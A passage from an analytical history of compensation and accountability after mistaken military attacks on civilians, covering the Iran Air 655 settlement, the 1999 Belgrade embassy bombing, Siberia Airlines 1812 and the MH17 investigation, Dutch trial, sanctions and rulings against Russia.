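300,000*w* + 150,000(248 − *w*) = 61,800,000,

so *w* is 164, leaving 84 others. The 164 wage earners account for $49.2 million and the others for $12.6 million.

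The result depends on the figure of 248 victims, but Iran had told the court that 254 Iranians were aboard, and the settlement does not explain the difference. With 254 victims, the same total would give 158 wage earners and 96 others. The governments apparently never published the annex listing the victims, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*.

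US consumer prices rose by about 25 per cent between the July 1989 offer and the settlement, and have slightly more than doubled since then. The table applies the 1989 rates to the same 248 victims, treating "full-time worker" and "wage earner" as the same group.

| | 1989 offer | 1989 offer in 1996 dollars | 1996 settlement | Settlement in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wage earner | $250,000 | $311,000 | $300,000 | About $630,000 |
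| Each other victim | $100,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 | About $315,000 |
| All 248 victims | $49.4 million | $61.5 million | $61.8 million | About $130 million |

After inflation, the families together therefore received almost exactly what the United States had offered in 1989. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that seven years of litigation brought them no more money. Relatives of children and others without wages received more than under the first offer, and relatives of wage earners received slightly less.

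The method of payment gave each government part of what it wanted. The United States put the families' money in a joint account of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Iran's central bank, at the Union Bank of Switzerland in Zurich. This gave Iran's government a formal role, which Washington had ruled out in 1988, but did not let it simply collect the money.

Neither side trusted the other to act first. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) reproduces a list of seven steps, including the payments and the end of the ICJ case, that were to happen at a single meeting. If any step failed, the agreement would become void. The meeting took place on 22 February.

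The agreement contains neither an admission nor a denial of liability. It notes that the United States had called the shootdown "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret. Iran gave up all claims over the incident and promised to protect the United States against any that Iranian state bodies might bring. Both governments agreed that the settlement would not be a legal precedent. The phrase "ex gratia" appears in Clinton's report but not in the agreement, which calls the families' money "compensation".

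The two governments then gave conflicting accounts of the deal. Clinton told Congress that no money would go to the government of Iran, but both governments had written in their joint request to the tribunal that the full $131.8 million "shall be paid to the Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran". Tehran presented the deal as a payment to Iran, and its news agency reported that $30 million was for the airliner, which American officials denied, according to The Spokesman-Review.

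The settlement text supports the American account, since it assigns none of the $70 million to the aircraft. But the tribunal's Iranian arbitrators added a remark that "the greater part" of the money was evidently for the ICJ case. The families' share was only 47 per cent of the total, so the arbitrators may have believed that some of the banking money was really for the airliner, though no published document confirms this.

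### Why both governments settled

The American government has said only that it settles such claims when a deal is "justified on a legal and technical basis" and that these deals have no political significance. Iran's reasons are not on record either, so any explanation must rest on what each side stood to lose.

The United States risked losing the argument over jurisdiction. In December 1996, ten months after the settlement, the ICJ agreed that the commerce clause of the Treaty of Amity allowed it to hear Iran's separate case about American attacks on its oil platforms. The judges might well have accepted the airliner case on the same basis, and American lawyers would then have had to defend the *Vincennes*'s presence in Iranian waters and its captain's mistake in court.

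Iran risked winning its case over Flight 655 without receiving compensation, as happened in the oil platforms case. Dawn reported in November 2003 that the judges in that case, which took eleven years, had found the American attacks unjustified but had rejected Iran's claim for compensation. A similar result over Flight 655 would have given Iran the finding of fault it wanted but no money for the families.

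The banking claims also made a deal easier, because they let the United States pay Iran for something other than the airliner. The tribunal had ruled in 1990 that American regulations on some Iranian letters of credit broke the 1981 agreement between the two countries, and had asked them to negotiate the consequences. Most of the $70 million was unlikely to reach Tehran. The United States put $15 million into the account from which the tribunal paid successful American claimants. Iran could use the other $55 million only to refill that account, pay its share of the tribunal's costs or settle its banks' old debts to Americans. Some of the $70 million came from balances already in frozen or escrow accounts.

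### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Three years later the United States mistakenly killed citizens of a much stronger state. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty people.

The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, but according to the American government, the CIA had nominated the wrong one. It had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, about 300 metres away. An officer had estimated the headquarters' position from street addresses, using maps that did not show the new embassy, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old site. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one, but the attack went ahead.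 Officers had also raised doubts before the shots at Flight 007 and Flight 655.

Large crowds gathered outside American missions in China. Protesters threw stones at the embassy in Beijing, trapping the ambassador inside for days, and burned the consul's residence in Chengdu. The government helped organise the protests, but the anger was real. Clinton apologised publicly on 10 May and spoke to President Jiang Zemin by telephone four days later. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. These steps were retorsion, since no treaty obliged China to hold such talks. China did not use or threaten force.

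In June an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing to explain the chain of errors. Chinese officials rejected the explanation, finding it hard to believe that the world's best-equipped military did not know the location of a major embassy that American diplomats had visited. In October the British newspaper *The Observer*, citing unnamed NATO sources, reported that the attack was deliberate because the embassy was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied this, and no public document has confirmed it. Error remains the better-supported explanation, but many Chinese people still believe the bombing was intentional.

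Payment still came quickly. On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, describing this as voluntary and without legal liability. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for China's embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic property. The United States therefore agreed to pay about six times as much for the building as for the casualties. Iran got nothing that the United States would describe as payment for its airliner.

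In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. This was harsher than the navy's response in 1988, which ended without any reprimand. China still called it inadequate and wanted those responsible severely punished.

The United States probably settled faster with China than with Iran largely because China had more to offer it. Clinton wanted to bring China into the World Trade Organization, and the two governments reached a trade agreement in November 1999, six months after the bombing. Direct relations also helped, because American and Chinese officials could negotiate without intermediaries and the United States did not object to paying a government it dealt with every day.

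### Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001

On 4 October 2001 a Tupolev airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk exploded over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people aboard, most of them Israelis or Russians. Ukrainian forces were firing air-defence missiles from the Crimean coast in an exercise that day. American officials soon said that a Ukrainian missile was the likely cause. Ukraine's military denied it, saying its missiles could not have reached the aircraft, and President Vladimir Putin of Russia at first accepted the denial.

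Ukraine's denial lasted little more than a week. Russian investigators found damage that matched the warhead of an S-200, a long-range missile used in the exercise, and concluded that the missile had missed its target drone and locked on to the airliner. On 13 October the defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, apologised to the relatives and conceded that Ukraine's military was involved, but said the cause was not yet fully established. President Leonid Kuchma played down the disaster, saying that others had made bigger mistakes, and accepted Kuzmuk's resignation later that month.

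In 2003 Ukraine agreed with Israel and Russia to pay $200,000 for each victim, about $15 million in all, without accepting legal liability. Neither Israel nor Russia imposed sanctions. Both had good relations with Ukraine, which had apologised before either had to press it very hard.

After agreeing to pay, Ukraine withdrew much of what it had conceded. Its prosecutors closed their criminal investigation in 2004 without finding that a missile had hit the airliner. Siberia Airlines sued the Ukrainian defence ministry for the loss of its aircraft, but a Kyiv court rejected the claim in 2011, relying on Ukrainian experts who disputed the Russian findings. Higher courts upheld the decision in 2012. Ukraine has therefore paid the families, although its courts do not accept that it killed their relatives.

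### The argument over ex gratia payment

Supporters of ex gratia payment point out that few governments will pay if paying amounts to admitting liability. The Soviet Union refused even to receive claims over Flight 007 and paid nothing. China received money for its casualties within three months of an attack that the two governments never agreed about. Ukraine paid within about two years. No court could have forced any of these governments to pay so soon, and some could not have been forced to pay at all.

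Critics reply that the paying government avoids a ruling and pays little. The *Vincennes* cost about a billion dollars, roughly sixteen times what the United States paid the Iranian families. A sum that small is unlikely to change how a navy trains its crews or where it sends its ships. An adverse judgment might do more, because it would affect what other governments and courts expect in the next case. The 1996 settlement is one reason the ICJ has still not decided whether an honest mistake is an excuse.

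Paying without admitting liability also hinders the development of a customary duty to compensate. Bulgaria, Israel, the United States and Ukraine all paid after killing foreign civilians by mistake, but their payments are not good evidence of such a duty because they disclaimed it each time. Iran objected to this approach in 1988, but offered $150,000 for each victim after its own forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

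Both sides of this argument have a point, since payment helps the relatives of those already dead, while a ruling would mostly help future passengers. The relatives of the Iranian victims did not sign the settlement that ended their government's case, but most of them probably gained from it, because the alternative was years of litigation with an uncertain result. Ex gratia payment only partly settles a dispute. It ended the legal claims over Flight 655 and the Belgrade embassy, but Iranian and Chinese officials went on treating the attacks as crimes.

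Iran told the ICJ that it had been willing to accept American money as partial compensation until the court ruled, but that Washington had shown no interest. This is one party's account. If it is accurate, the United States could have paid the families years earlier and left the question of fault to the court, so it was paying to end the case as well as to compensate them.

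## MH17, 2014 to 2022: establishing who fired the missile

The Soviet Union and the United States each admitted within days that their forces had shot down an airliner, but Russia has never admitted any part in the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The missile came from territory held by separatist fighters, so investigators had to use metal fragments, photographs and telephone calls to work out who had fired it. They took almost four years to trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and another four and a half years passed before a court convicted anyone.

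The Boeing 777 left Amsterdam for Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 with 298 people aboard, including 193 Dutch citizens, 43 Malaysians and 27 Australians. Its route crossed eastern Ukraine, where the army was fighting separatists of the self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic (DPR). Sixteen military aircraft had been lost to enemy fire there in the preceding weeks, according to the BBC's *MH17 report*. Ukraine had closed the airspace to airliners only below 32,000 feet, and Flight 17 was at 33,000. That day 160 airliners crossed the area before Ukraine closed it completely. The Dutch Safety Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash* concludes that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace earlier, and that airlines assumed any open airspace was safe.

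### The first days

At 16:20 local time a warhead exploded just outside the cockpit. Fourteen minutes later the Russian television channel LifeNews reported that rebels had shot down a Ukrainian An-26 transport aircraft. A social media page that carried news of the separatist commander Igor Girkin made the same claim and added that the separatists had warned Ukraine not to fly in "our sky". A separatist press officer phoned the photographer Jérôme Sessini about a downed military aircraft. Sessini was on his way to the crash site when a journalist called to say it was a Malaysian airliner.

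The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020) describes how the story then changed. By about 18:00 LifeNews had dropped the rebels' claim and was blaming the Ukrainian army. In intercepted calls at about 16:40, separatists thought they had shot down a Ukrainian Su-25 jet. Two hours later they said that the jet had shot down the airliner and that they had then shot down the jet.

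Girkin told Russian investigators that he had not written the post, and the page's editors said they had copied it from a forum, so it is not a confession by him. But together with the broadcast and the calls, it is good evidence of what people on the separatist side believed before they had a reason to lie.

The wreckage fell across about 50 square kilometres of separatist-held land. Armed men restricted foreign monitors, and bodies lay in the open for days and in some cases for months. On 21 July the separatist prime minister, Alexander Borodai, rang a Russian number and asked for "the boss", wanting instructions about the refrigerated wagons and the flight recorders. Malaysia's prime minister had negotiated directly with Borodai. That night the separatists gave the recorders to a Malaysian delegation, and a train took most of the recovered bodies to government-held Kharkiv.

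On the same day, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2166, which Australia had drafted. It condemned the downing, demanded safe access to the site and called on all states to cooperate in holding those responsible to account. Russia voted for the resolution, which did not attribute the downing to anyone. Investigators relied on the resolution that October when they first asked Moscow for all relevant information.

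### The target the crew may have had in mind

Ukraine told the investigators that all its military aircraft were on the ground when the missile was launched. The Dutch Safety Board's *MH17 Crash* reports that no military aircraft was within 30 kilometres of the airliner. The crew therefore probably aimed at the airliner, apparently mistaking it for something else, rather than hitting it while aiming at a military aircraft.

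In *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020), the Dutch Public Prosecution Service doubted that an intercepted call, which at first seemed to explain the launch, had contributed to it. At 16:18 a man named Stelmakh told the separatist commander Igor Bezler that a "bird" was flying towards him. Bezler asked whether it was a reconnaissance aircraft or a big one, and Stelmakh answered that he could not see it through the clouds. The call ended 47 seconds before the estimated launch, but a Buk crew needs at least two and a half minutes to bring a launcher from standby to full readiness. Investigators also found no sign that Bezler's information reached the crew. By the time of the call, MH17 had flown 30 kilometres past Stelmakh's telephone mast, and a Singapore Airlines jet was slightly closer to the mast.

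The same prosecutors rejected a theory from Ukraine's security service, the SBU, that Russia had planned to shoot down an Aeroflot airliner and blame Ukraine. The supposed launch site was too far from the Aeroflot flight's path.

The best direct evidence of a mistake comes from a separatist fighter known in court only as M58. He was near the launch site and described his comrades' joy when they thought they had hit a military aircraft, then their horror when they learned it was an airliner. The separatists also had a motive to shoot at Ukrainian aircraft, because they had suffered heavy losses in air strikes the day before. Mistaken identity is the most likely explanation, but the crew has never confirmed it, and nobody has publicly identified its members or the person who gave the order to fire.

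### From the warhead to a field

Ukraine delegated the air-safety investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, which reported in October 2015. The Board found small steel cubes and bow-tie shapes in the wreckage and in the bodies of three crew members in the cockpit. They matched the fragments in the 9N314M, a warhead for Buk missiles. Some fragments were coated with melted cockpit glass, so they had come from outside the aircraft. The cockpit voice recorder also captured a 2.3-millisecond sound, and differences between the recordings from its four microphones placed the explosion above the left side of the cockpit.

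The Safety Board could only narrow the launch area to 320 square kilometres, and its mandate did not include finding the exact site or the culprits. That was the task of the Joint Investigation Team (JIT), made up of police and prosecutors from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine. In September 2016 the JIT announced that the missile had come from a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, which the separatists controlled.

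Photographs were the most important evidence for the location of the launch field. A resident of Torez photographed a rising trail of smoke from a balcony at about 16:25, and someone in Snizhne photographed a trail from another angle. The lines of sight from the two cameras crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images showed no damage in the field there on 16 July, but by 20 July it had a burnt patch in one corner and new vehicle tracks more than three metres wide. Dutch meteorologists used the wind to estimate where the fire had started, and a witness to the launch pointed to the same place.

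American intelligence agencies confirmed in 2016 that they had detected a launch about six kilometres south of Snizhne, though Washington never published the data. Calculations from the damage to the airliner were less precise. The launch area estimated by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre included the place where the fire began, while the Belgian Royal Military Academy's ended just short of it.

Telephone intercepts showed how the weapon had reached the field. In calls on the morning of 17 July, separatists discussed escorting a "Buk" to the area, and their phones connected to one mast after another along the route. Much of this material came through the SBU, Ukraine's security service. Because Ukraine was both a party to the war and a member of the investigation, the intercepts needed support from independent evidence.

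The Joint Investigation Team checked a photograph of the launcher in Donetsk against light conditions, phone data and witness statements. Someone had emailed it to the investigators in 2017 without any data on when or where it was taken. Internet researchers placed it on Illicha Avenue, and meteorologists calculated from the light that, if the date was 17 July, the time was between 08:48 and 09:32. At 09:08 an escort's phone was connected to a mast on that avenue, and during the call the man told someone beside him to stop in the left lane, where the launcher is in the photograph. Three witnesses had mentioned that lane in 2015, two years before the picture became public.

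The police also traced the truck that pulled the launcher. A magazine picture showed a telephone number on its side, which led them to a hire company in Donetsk. The owner said that armed separatists had taken over his premises on 8 July, and he produced the receipt they had given him. The man who had signed it later gave a statement as well. The launcher carries four missiles in a video from the morning of the shootdown, but one is missing in a video from Luhansk early the next day.

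### The launcher from Kursk

Bellingcat, a research group that works from public material such as social media posts, was the first to trace the launcher to a Russian unit. The British blogger Eliot Higgins had founded the group days before the shootdown. Soldiers and passers-by in Russia had posted pictures of a military convoy in June 2014, and Bellingcat noticed that one of the convoy's launchers resembled the one in Donetsk. The middle digit of the launcher's number was illegible, so the group called it 3x2. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) describes soldiers of the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. The group hid the soldiers' names in the public version and gave the full version to the JIT.

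For its own comparison, the JIT listed 15 features of the launcher in the pictures from Ukraine, including markings, dents and a wheel without spokes, second from the back on the right side. Investigators then collected 2,481 images of Buk launchers, mostly from Russia and Ukraine. Only one launcher, 3x2, had all 15 features. To be sure about the wheel, which was hard to see in the Ukrainian video, they scanned both types of wheel and simulated the shadow each would cast at that place and time.

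On 24 May 2018 the JIT named the brigade (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, *Update investigation JIT MH17*, 2018). Wilbert Paulissen, a senior Dutch police officer, acknowledged that Bellingcat had reached the same conclusion earlier, but said the JIT needed evidence that would stand up in court.

Comparing photographs cannot rule out an identical launcher that was never photographed, but the fifteen shared features make one unlikely. Other pictures show the convoy travelling from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border in late June. Russia could have undermined the finding by showing where launcher 3x2 was in July. When prosecutors asked where it had been, Russia replied that the Ukrainian pictures were fakes and that it therefore had no reason to answer.

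The day after the announcement, the Netherlands and Australia said they held Russia responsible. This began the legal actions that later led to rulings against Russia as a state. NATO's secretary general called on Russia to accept responsibility.

The JIT also investigated who had approved the delivery. In February 2023 it announced "strong indications" that President Putin had decided to supply the separatists with heavier air-defence weapons, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17 strong indications that Russian president decided on supplying Buk* (2023). In an intercepted call from June 2014, a separatist was told that the decision had to wait because the only person who could make it was at a summit in France. Putin was there at the time for the D-Day commemorations. The JIT did not consider the evidence enough for a prosecution, and Putin had immunity as head of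 state. With no other leads, it suspended the investigation.

### Russia's changing accounts

Russian officials, state media and the missile's manufacturer offered several explanations, some of which contradicted each other. The table lists the main ones and what investigators found when they tested them.

| Date | Claim | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | The Defence Ministry's radar had detected a Ukrainian Su-25 fighter near the airliner | In 2016 the ministry described the same radar traces as falling wreckage |
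| July 2014 | Satellite photos showed Ukrainian Buk launchers near the village of Zaroshchenske on 17 July | A field that looked untouched in the photo had been ploughed by 16 July |
| November 2014 | A satellite photo on Russian state television showed a fighter firing at the airliner | The channel's chief editor admitted in 2019 that the photo was manipulated |
| June 2015 | The manufacturer, Almaz-Antey, calculated that the missile came from Zaroshchenske | Belgian experts called this impossible, and separatists said on the phone that they had held the village |
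| September 2018 | The videos of the launcher in Ukraine were fakes | Dutch forensic experts found no sign of manipulation |
| September 2018 | The missile went to a unit in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and never came back | The records Russia provided end in 1987 |

At first Russian officials mostly blamed a fighter jet. After the Safety Board told governments in 2015 that a Buk had caused the crash, they mostly blamed a Ukrainian Buk. The Defence Ministry also contradicted itself about the Luhansk video. In 2014 it accepted the video as genuine but said it showed a town under Ukrainian control, citing a billboard address that does not appear in the footage. In 2018 it called the same video a fake.

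From October 2015 Dutch prosecutors repeatedly asked Russia for the original files of its satellite photos. Russia replied only in March 2020, a week before the trial, saying it had not kept the pictures of Zaroshchenske because clouds had covered more than 90 per cent of the image from 18 July. Yet the picture its defence ministry had presented for that day showed a clear view of an empty field.

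The Russian missile records were the most serious counter-evidence. They were detailed, and their serial numbers matched parts that the JIT had recovered in eastern Ukraine. But they gave the assembly date as 24 December 1986, while the recovered engine casing was dated 15 December. The missile does not appear in the corresponding Ukrainian logbook, which begins in September 1991, and prosecutors could not establish what had happened to it between its assembly and that date. Even if the Russian records are authentic, they do not show who had the missile in 2014 or account for the pictures of a launcher from Kursk.

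In May 2018 Russia's Foreign Ministry called the JIT's finding "nothing but an allegation" meant to damage Russia's image, according to TASS's *Foreign Ministry*. Soviet officials had also blamed their opponents in 1983, but they ended the argument over who fired by admitting that a Soviet fighter had. Russia's complete denial prolonged that argument for years.

### The sanctions of July 2014

Western governments imposed sanctions within two weeks, long before most of this evidence existed. They had been preparing many of these measures since Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. By July, the United States and the European Union had frozen the assets of Russian officials and banned them from travelling, and EU leaders had asked for plans for wider economic measures. On 16 July, the day before the shootdown, the United States restricted finance for two large Russian banks and two energy companies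 because of the war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. EU leaders agreed the same evening to sanction companies and halt the European Investment Bank's new lending to Russia.

| Area | In place or agreed by 16 July | Added by early August |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | United States: limits on two banks and two energy companies | United States: three more banks. EU: limits on five state-owned banks |
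| Arms | United States: asset freezes on eight arms companies | EU: embargo on new arms contracts |
| Oil technology | None | United States and EU: restrictions on exports for deep-water, Arctic and shale projects |

The shootdown probably influenced EU sanctions more than US sanctions. The United States was already tightening its sanctions and would probably have continued without the shootdown. Several European governments had resisted economic sanctions because their companies traded heavily with Russia. On 22 July EU foreign ministers asked for proposals covering finance, arms and technology, and governments agreed on the package a week later. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission cited the deaths of almost 300 civilians when they announced it.

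However, the sanctions were officially a response to Russia's actions in Ukraine. In March 2015 EU leaders tied their removal to full implementation of the Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting in the Donbas. Russia could therefore have had them lifted without admitting anything about Flight 17 or paying the families. The arms embargo exempted existing contracts, so France could continue for a time with its sale of two warships to Russia. Malaysia, whose airline had lost the aircraft, imposed no sanctions. The shootdown therefore explains the speed of the European measures and some of their severity, but not the policy of sanctioning Russia.

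Sanctions that seem to be about the airliner can have other causes. The Dutch court later said that governments had sanctioned Almaz-Antey, the missile's manufacturer, in connection with MH17, but the United States had frozen the company's assets the day before the airliner was hit. The EU's decision of 30 July mentions separatists using Russian weapons to shoot down aircraft. The connection is clearer in Australia's decision in July 2023 to sanction the commander of the 53rd Brigade and two men whom the Dutch court had convicted.

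Russia retaliated on 7 August 2014 by banning most food imports from the countries that had sanctioned it.

### The vetoed tribunal

The five JIT countries wanted an international court to try the suspects. Malaysia presented a draft resolution to the Security Council for a tribunal under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which would have legally required Russia to hand over suspects and evidence.

On 29 July 2015 eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a draft resolution to create a tribunal, and Angola, China and Venezuela abstained. Russia vetoed it, arguing that a tribunal was premature while the investigation was unfinished and that it might not be impartial. The first objection had some merit, since the Joint Investigation Team (JIT) had not yet announced any findings. But Russia was the government with the most to lose from a tribunal. The Council had never created one after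 a shootdown, and nobody had seriously tried to get one in 1983 or 1988.

A trial went ahead despite the veto. Ukraine had jurisdiction because the airliner was shot down over its territory, and it transferred that jurisdiction to the Netherlands. The Dutch court could therefore try suspects for all 298 deaths, whatever the victims' nationality, but it could not compel Russia to cooperate.

### The trial in the Netherlands

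In June 2019 prosecutors named four suspects but admitted that they were unlikely to appear in court, DutchNews.nl (2019) reported. Igor Girkin, a former colonel in the Russian security service FSB, had been the DPR's minister of defence. Sergey Dubinskiy, also Russian, ranked just below him. Oleg Pulatov, another Russian, commanded troops around Snizhne, and Leonid Kharchenko, a Ukrainian, led a unit under Dubinskiy. Prosecutors charged all four with causing a fatal aircraft crash and with 298 murders. The trial opened on 9 March 2020. None of the accused attended, and only Pulatov sent lawyers.

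On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague sentenced Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko to life imprisonment and acquitted Pulatov. According to its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges could not establish who had fired the missile, so they looked at what each of the accused had contributed. Dubinskiy had arranged for the launcher to come from Russia and had ordered its escort, and Kharchenko had taken it to the field and had it guarded. There was no proof that Girkin knew of the launcher before the missile was fired, but the judges convicted him because he had the authority to decide whether such weapons were used, had accepted their use against aircraft before, and had helped to get the launcher back to Russia.

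Pulatov knew about the launcher and did not object to it. But the judges found no evidence that he had contributed to its use or could have overruled Dubinskiy's order.

#### Why the mistake was no defence

The judges accepted that whoever fired had probably believed the aircraft was military, but they held that such an error "does not detract from the intent and the premeditation". Under Dutch law, murder means killing another person intentionally and with premeditation, even if the killer is wrong about who the victim is. A Buk launch cannot be an impulse, because the crew has to identify a target, check it and decide to fire. Anyone who launches a missile at an aircraft also knows that the people aboard will die.

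This reasoning depended on the accused not having combatant immunity, which protects soldiers fighting for a state from prosecution by other states for lawful attacks on enemy forces. With immunity, they could have argued that the downing was a mistake made during a lawful attack on a military aircraft. The judges found that the war was an international conflict because Russia had exercised "overall control" over the DPR since mid-May 2014. They cited its supply of money, weapons and training, and its influence over appointments and military operations. But immunity also required Russia to accept the DPR's fighters as part of its own forces. Russia denied any control over them, and the accused denied that they had belonged to the Russian army. The judges therefore treated them as civilians with no right to shoot at any aircraft, even a military one.

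Russia's denial of involvement may have helped it resist claims against the state, but it left its allies without their best defence. The judgment also has limited value as a precedent for other mistaken attacks, because it does not show how a court would treat members of regular armed forces, such as the captain of the *Vincennes* or a uniformed crew whose automated weapon picked the wrong target. The finding of overall control did not settle Russia's own responsibility either. The judges used it to classify the war, and overall control is a looser test than the control over particular operations that the International Court of Justice required in the Nicaragua case.

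The judges did take the mistake into account in sentencing. They acknowledged that deliberately destroying an airliner would have been worse than destroying a military aircraft, and that this affected the degree of blame. They still imposed life sentences because of the number of deaths and because the accused had helped remove the evidence and lied about their part.

#### How fair the trial was

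Three of the four accused had no lawyer in court, so it matters that the judges scrutinised the prosecution's case. They rejected its theory that the four had formed a close-knit group to shoot down Ukrainian aircraft. They also criticised prosecutors for publishing the suspects' names and photographs, and for putting evidence online in May 2022, during the trial, which they said violated due process. They concluded that neither mistake had made the trial unfair.

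Pulatov's lawyers seriously tested the prosecution evidence, though only in his case. They argued that a Ukrainian crew near Zaroshchenske had been aiming at an Air India flight. The judges found that the Air India aircraft was out of range by then, and that a missile guided by radar pointed east could not have detected an airliner approaching from the north-west.

Moscow called the verdict "scandalous", according to Kemp's *Three Sentenced to Life for Flight MH17 Downing* (2022). No one appealed. Prosecutors accepted Pulatov's acquittal partly because the judgment's findings on the evidence and on Russia's role could help other legal proceedings, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Netherlands Public Prosecution Service does not appeal the judgement in criminal case MH17* (2022).

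The court also ordered the three men to pay the relatives more than €16 million. It could not enforce the prison sentences or the payment, because the men were out of its reach and Russia does not extradite its citizens. In January 2024 a Moscow court sentenced Girkin to four years in prison on an unrelated charge of inciting extremism, after he had criticised Putin's conduct of the war in Ukraine.

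### Why no government responded with force

The Netherlands lost more citizens on Flight 17 than the United States had lost on Flight 007, but neither it nor any other government threatened Russia with force. Australia and the Netherlands came closest to sending troops when they considered an armed mission, but only to protect the crash site. On 27 July 2014 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that gaining military superiority in the area was not realistic. The two governments sent unarmed police instead. The police reached the site on 31 July and left a week later because of the fighting.

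The Dutch government had no useful military option. Russia had nuclear weapons and troops just across the border, and the Dutch depended on the separatists for the return of the bodies, which was the relatives' most urgent need. The NATO treaty did not oblige the Netherlands' allies to help, because it covers attacks on members' territory and forces, and this was a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine, which was not a member. President Obama had already ruled out fighting over Ukraine, and the United States did not agree to supply Ukraine with lethal weapons until 2017.

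The apparent mistake and the slow attribution also reduced the pressure to retaliate. Nobody claimed that Russia had wanted to kill Dutch holidaymakers, so governments had no further attack on airliners to deter. By the time the JIT identified the Russian brigade, nearly four years had passed and the Dutch government had chosen to seek accountability through the courts. Sanctions had given governments a way to respond without force in the first weeks.

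Ukraine was already at war, so a military response to the shootdown is harder to separate from the existing fighting. President Petro Poroshenko ordered his troops to hold their fire within 40 kilometres of the crash site, although battles continued nearby. In August regular Russian troops entered the Donbas in larger numbers and defeated the Ukrainian army at Ilovaisk. Russia intervened to rescue the separatists, who were losing the war, and there is no evidence that the shootdown prompted it to do so.

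## MH17, 2022 to 2026: rulings against Russia and no payment

The Dutch court convicted three men but did not decide whether Russia itself had broken international law. In May 2018, the day after investigators traced the launcher to a Russian brigade, the Netherlands and Australia had notified Russia that they held it responsible and asked it to negotiate. The legal dispute between the governments dates from then, because the International Law Commission's articles require a state that wants reparation to give notice of its claim.

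The three governments began talks in 2019. In July 2020 the Netherlands also sued Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, where relatives of the victims already had cases pending. Russia left the talks that October, calling the lawsuit an unfriendly act that made further talks pointless. Its departure probably made it easier for its opponents to take the dispute to the ICAO Council, because the Chicago Convention allows this only if negotiation cannot settle the dispute.

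### The case before the ICAO Council

Australia and the Netherlands filed their case on 14 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They used Article 84 of the Convention, which allows the Council to decide disputes about the treaty. The complaining state files a written case, and the other state can object that the Council has no jurisdiction before it responds on the substance. The members then hear both sides and vote. A decision needs a majority of all 36 members. Parties to the dispute may not vote, which excluded Australia. The losing state can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or an arbitral tribunal.

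The Council's members are government delegates, not judges, so a vote can reflect foreign policy as well as law. Russia has called the Council politically biased and under Western control. The charge of bias has some merit, but Western governments alone did not have the nineteen votes needed.

Russia first objected to the Council's jurisdiction. The Council rejected the objection in March 2023, as the Australian government announced in *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 Legal Proceedings* (Wong and Dreyfus, 2023). Russia withdrew from the case in June 2024, saying that it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction over the matter, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). Russia has itself used the same procedure, Article 84, against 37 states that closed their airspace to it or imposed aviation sanctions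 after the 2022 invasion. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* analyses that case.

The Council continued without Russia, and on 12 May 2025 it voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law" and that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A large majority voted in favour, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council*. ICAO said this was the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

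On 30 June the Council issued its reasons and ordered the parties to begin good-faith negotiations on reparation immediately (Government of the Netherlands, *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*). The order did not set an amount. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, said the order required Russia to negotiate "full reparations" (Dougherty, 2025, *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack*). The two governments had asked the Council to oversee the talks to hold Russia to a timetable.

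Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, quotes the main passage of the decision, in which the Council stated that military operations that comply with the laws of war do not violate Article 3 bis. A state whose missile hits an airliner could therefore still argue that its forces had attacked lawfully but made a mistake, so the finding against Russia depends on whether this launch broke the laws of war.

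ICAO has little power to enforce such a decision. Under Article 88 of the Convention, the Assembly suspends the voting rights of a state in default, but Russia had already lost its Council seat in the 2022 election. It failed to regain the seat in 2025. The Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Russia blocked from ICAO Council* describes that defeat as a response to the invasion of Ukraine and to violations of aviation rules, so the defeat is not evidence that governments were punishing Russia for Flight 17.

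### Intent and mistake at the European Court

On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found Russia responsible for the deaths of all 298 people aboard MH17. The ruling covered the Dutch case and three brought by Ukraine. In January 2022 Russia had argued that the Court should not hear the Dutch case. It left the European Convention on Human Rights that September but remained answerable for earlier events, and it took no part in the final stage of the case.

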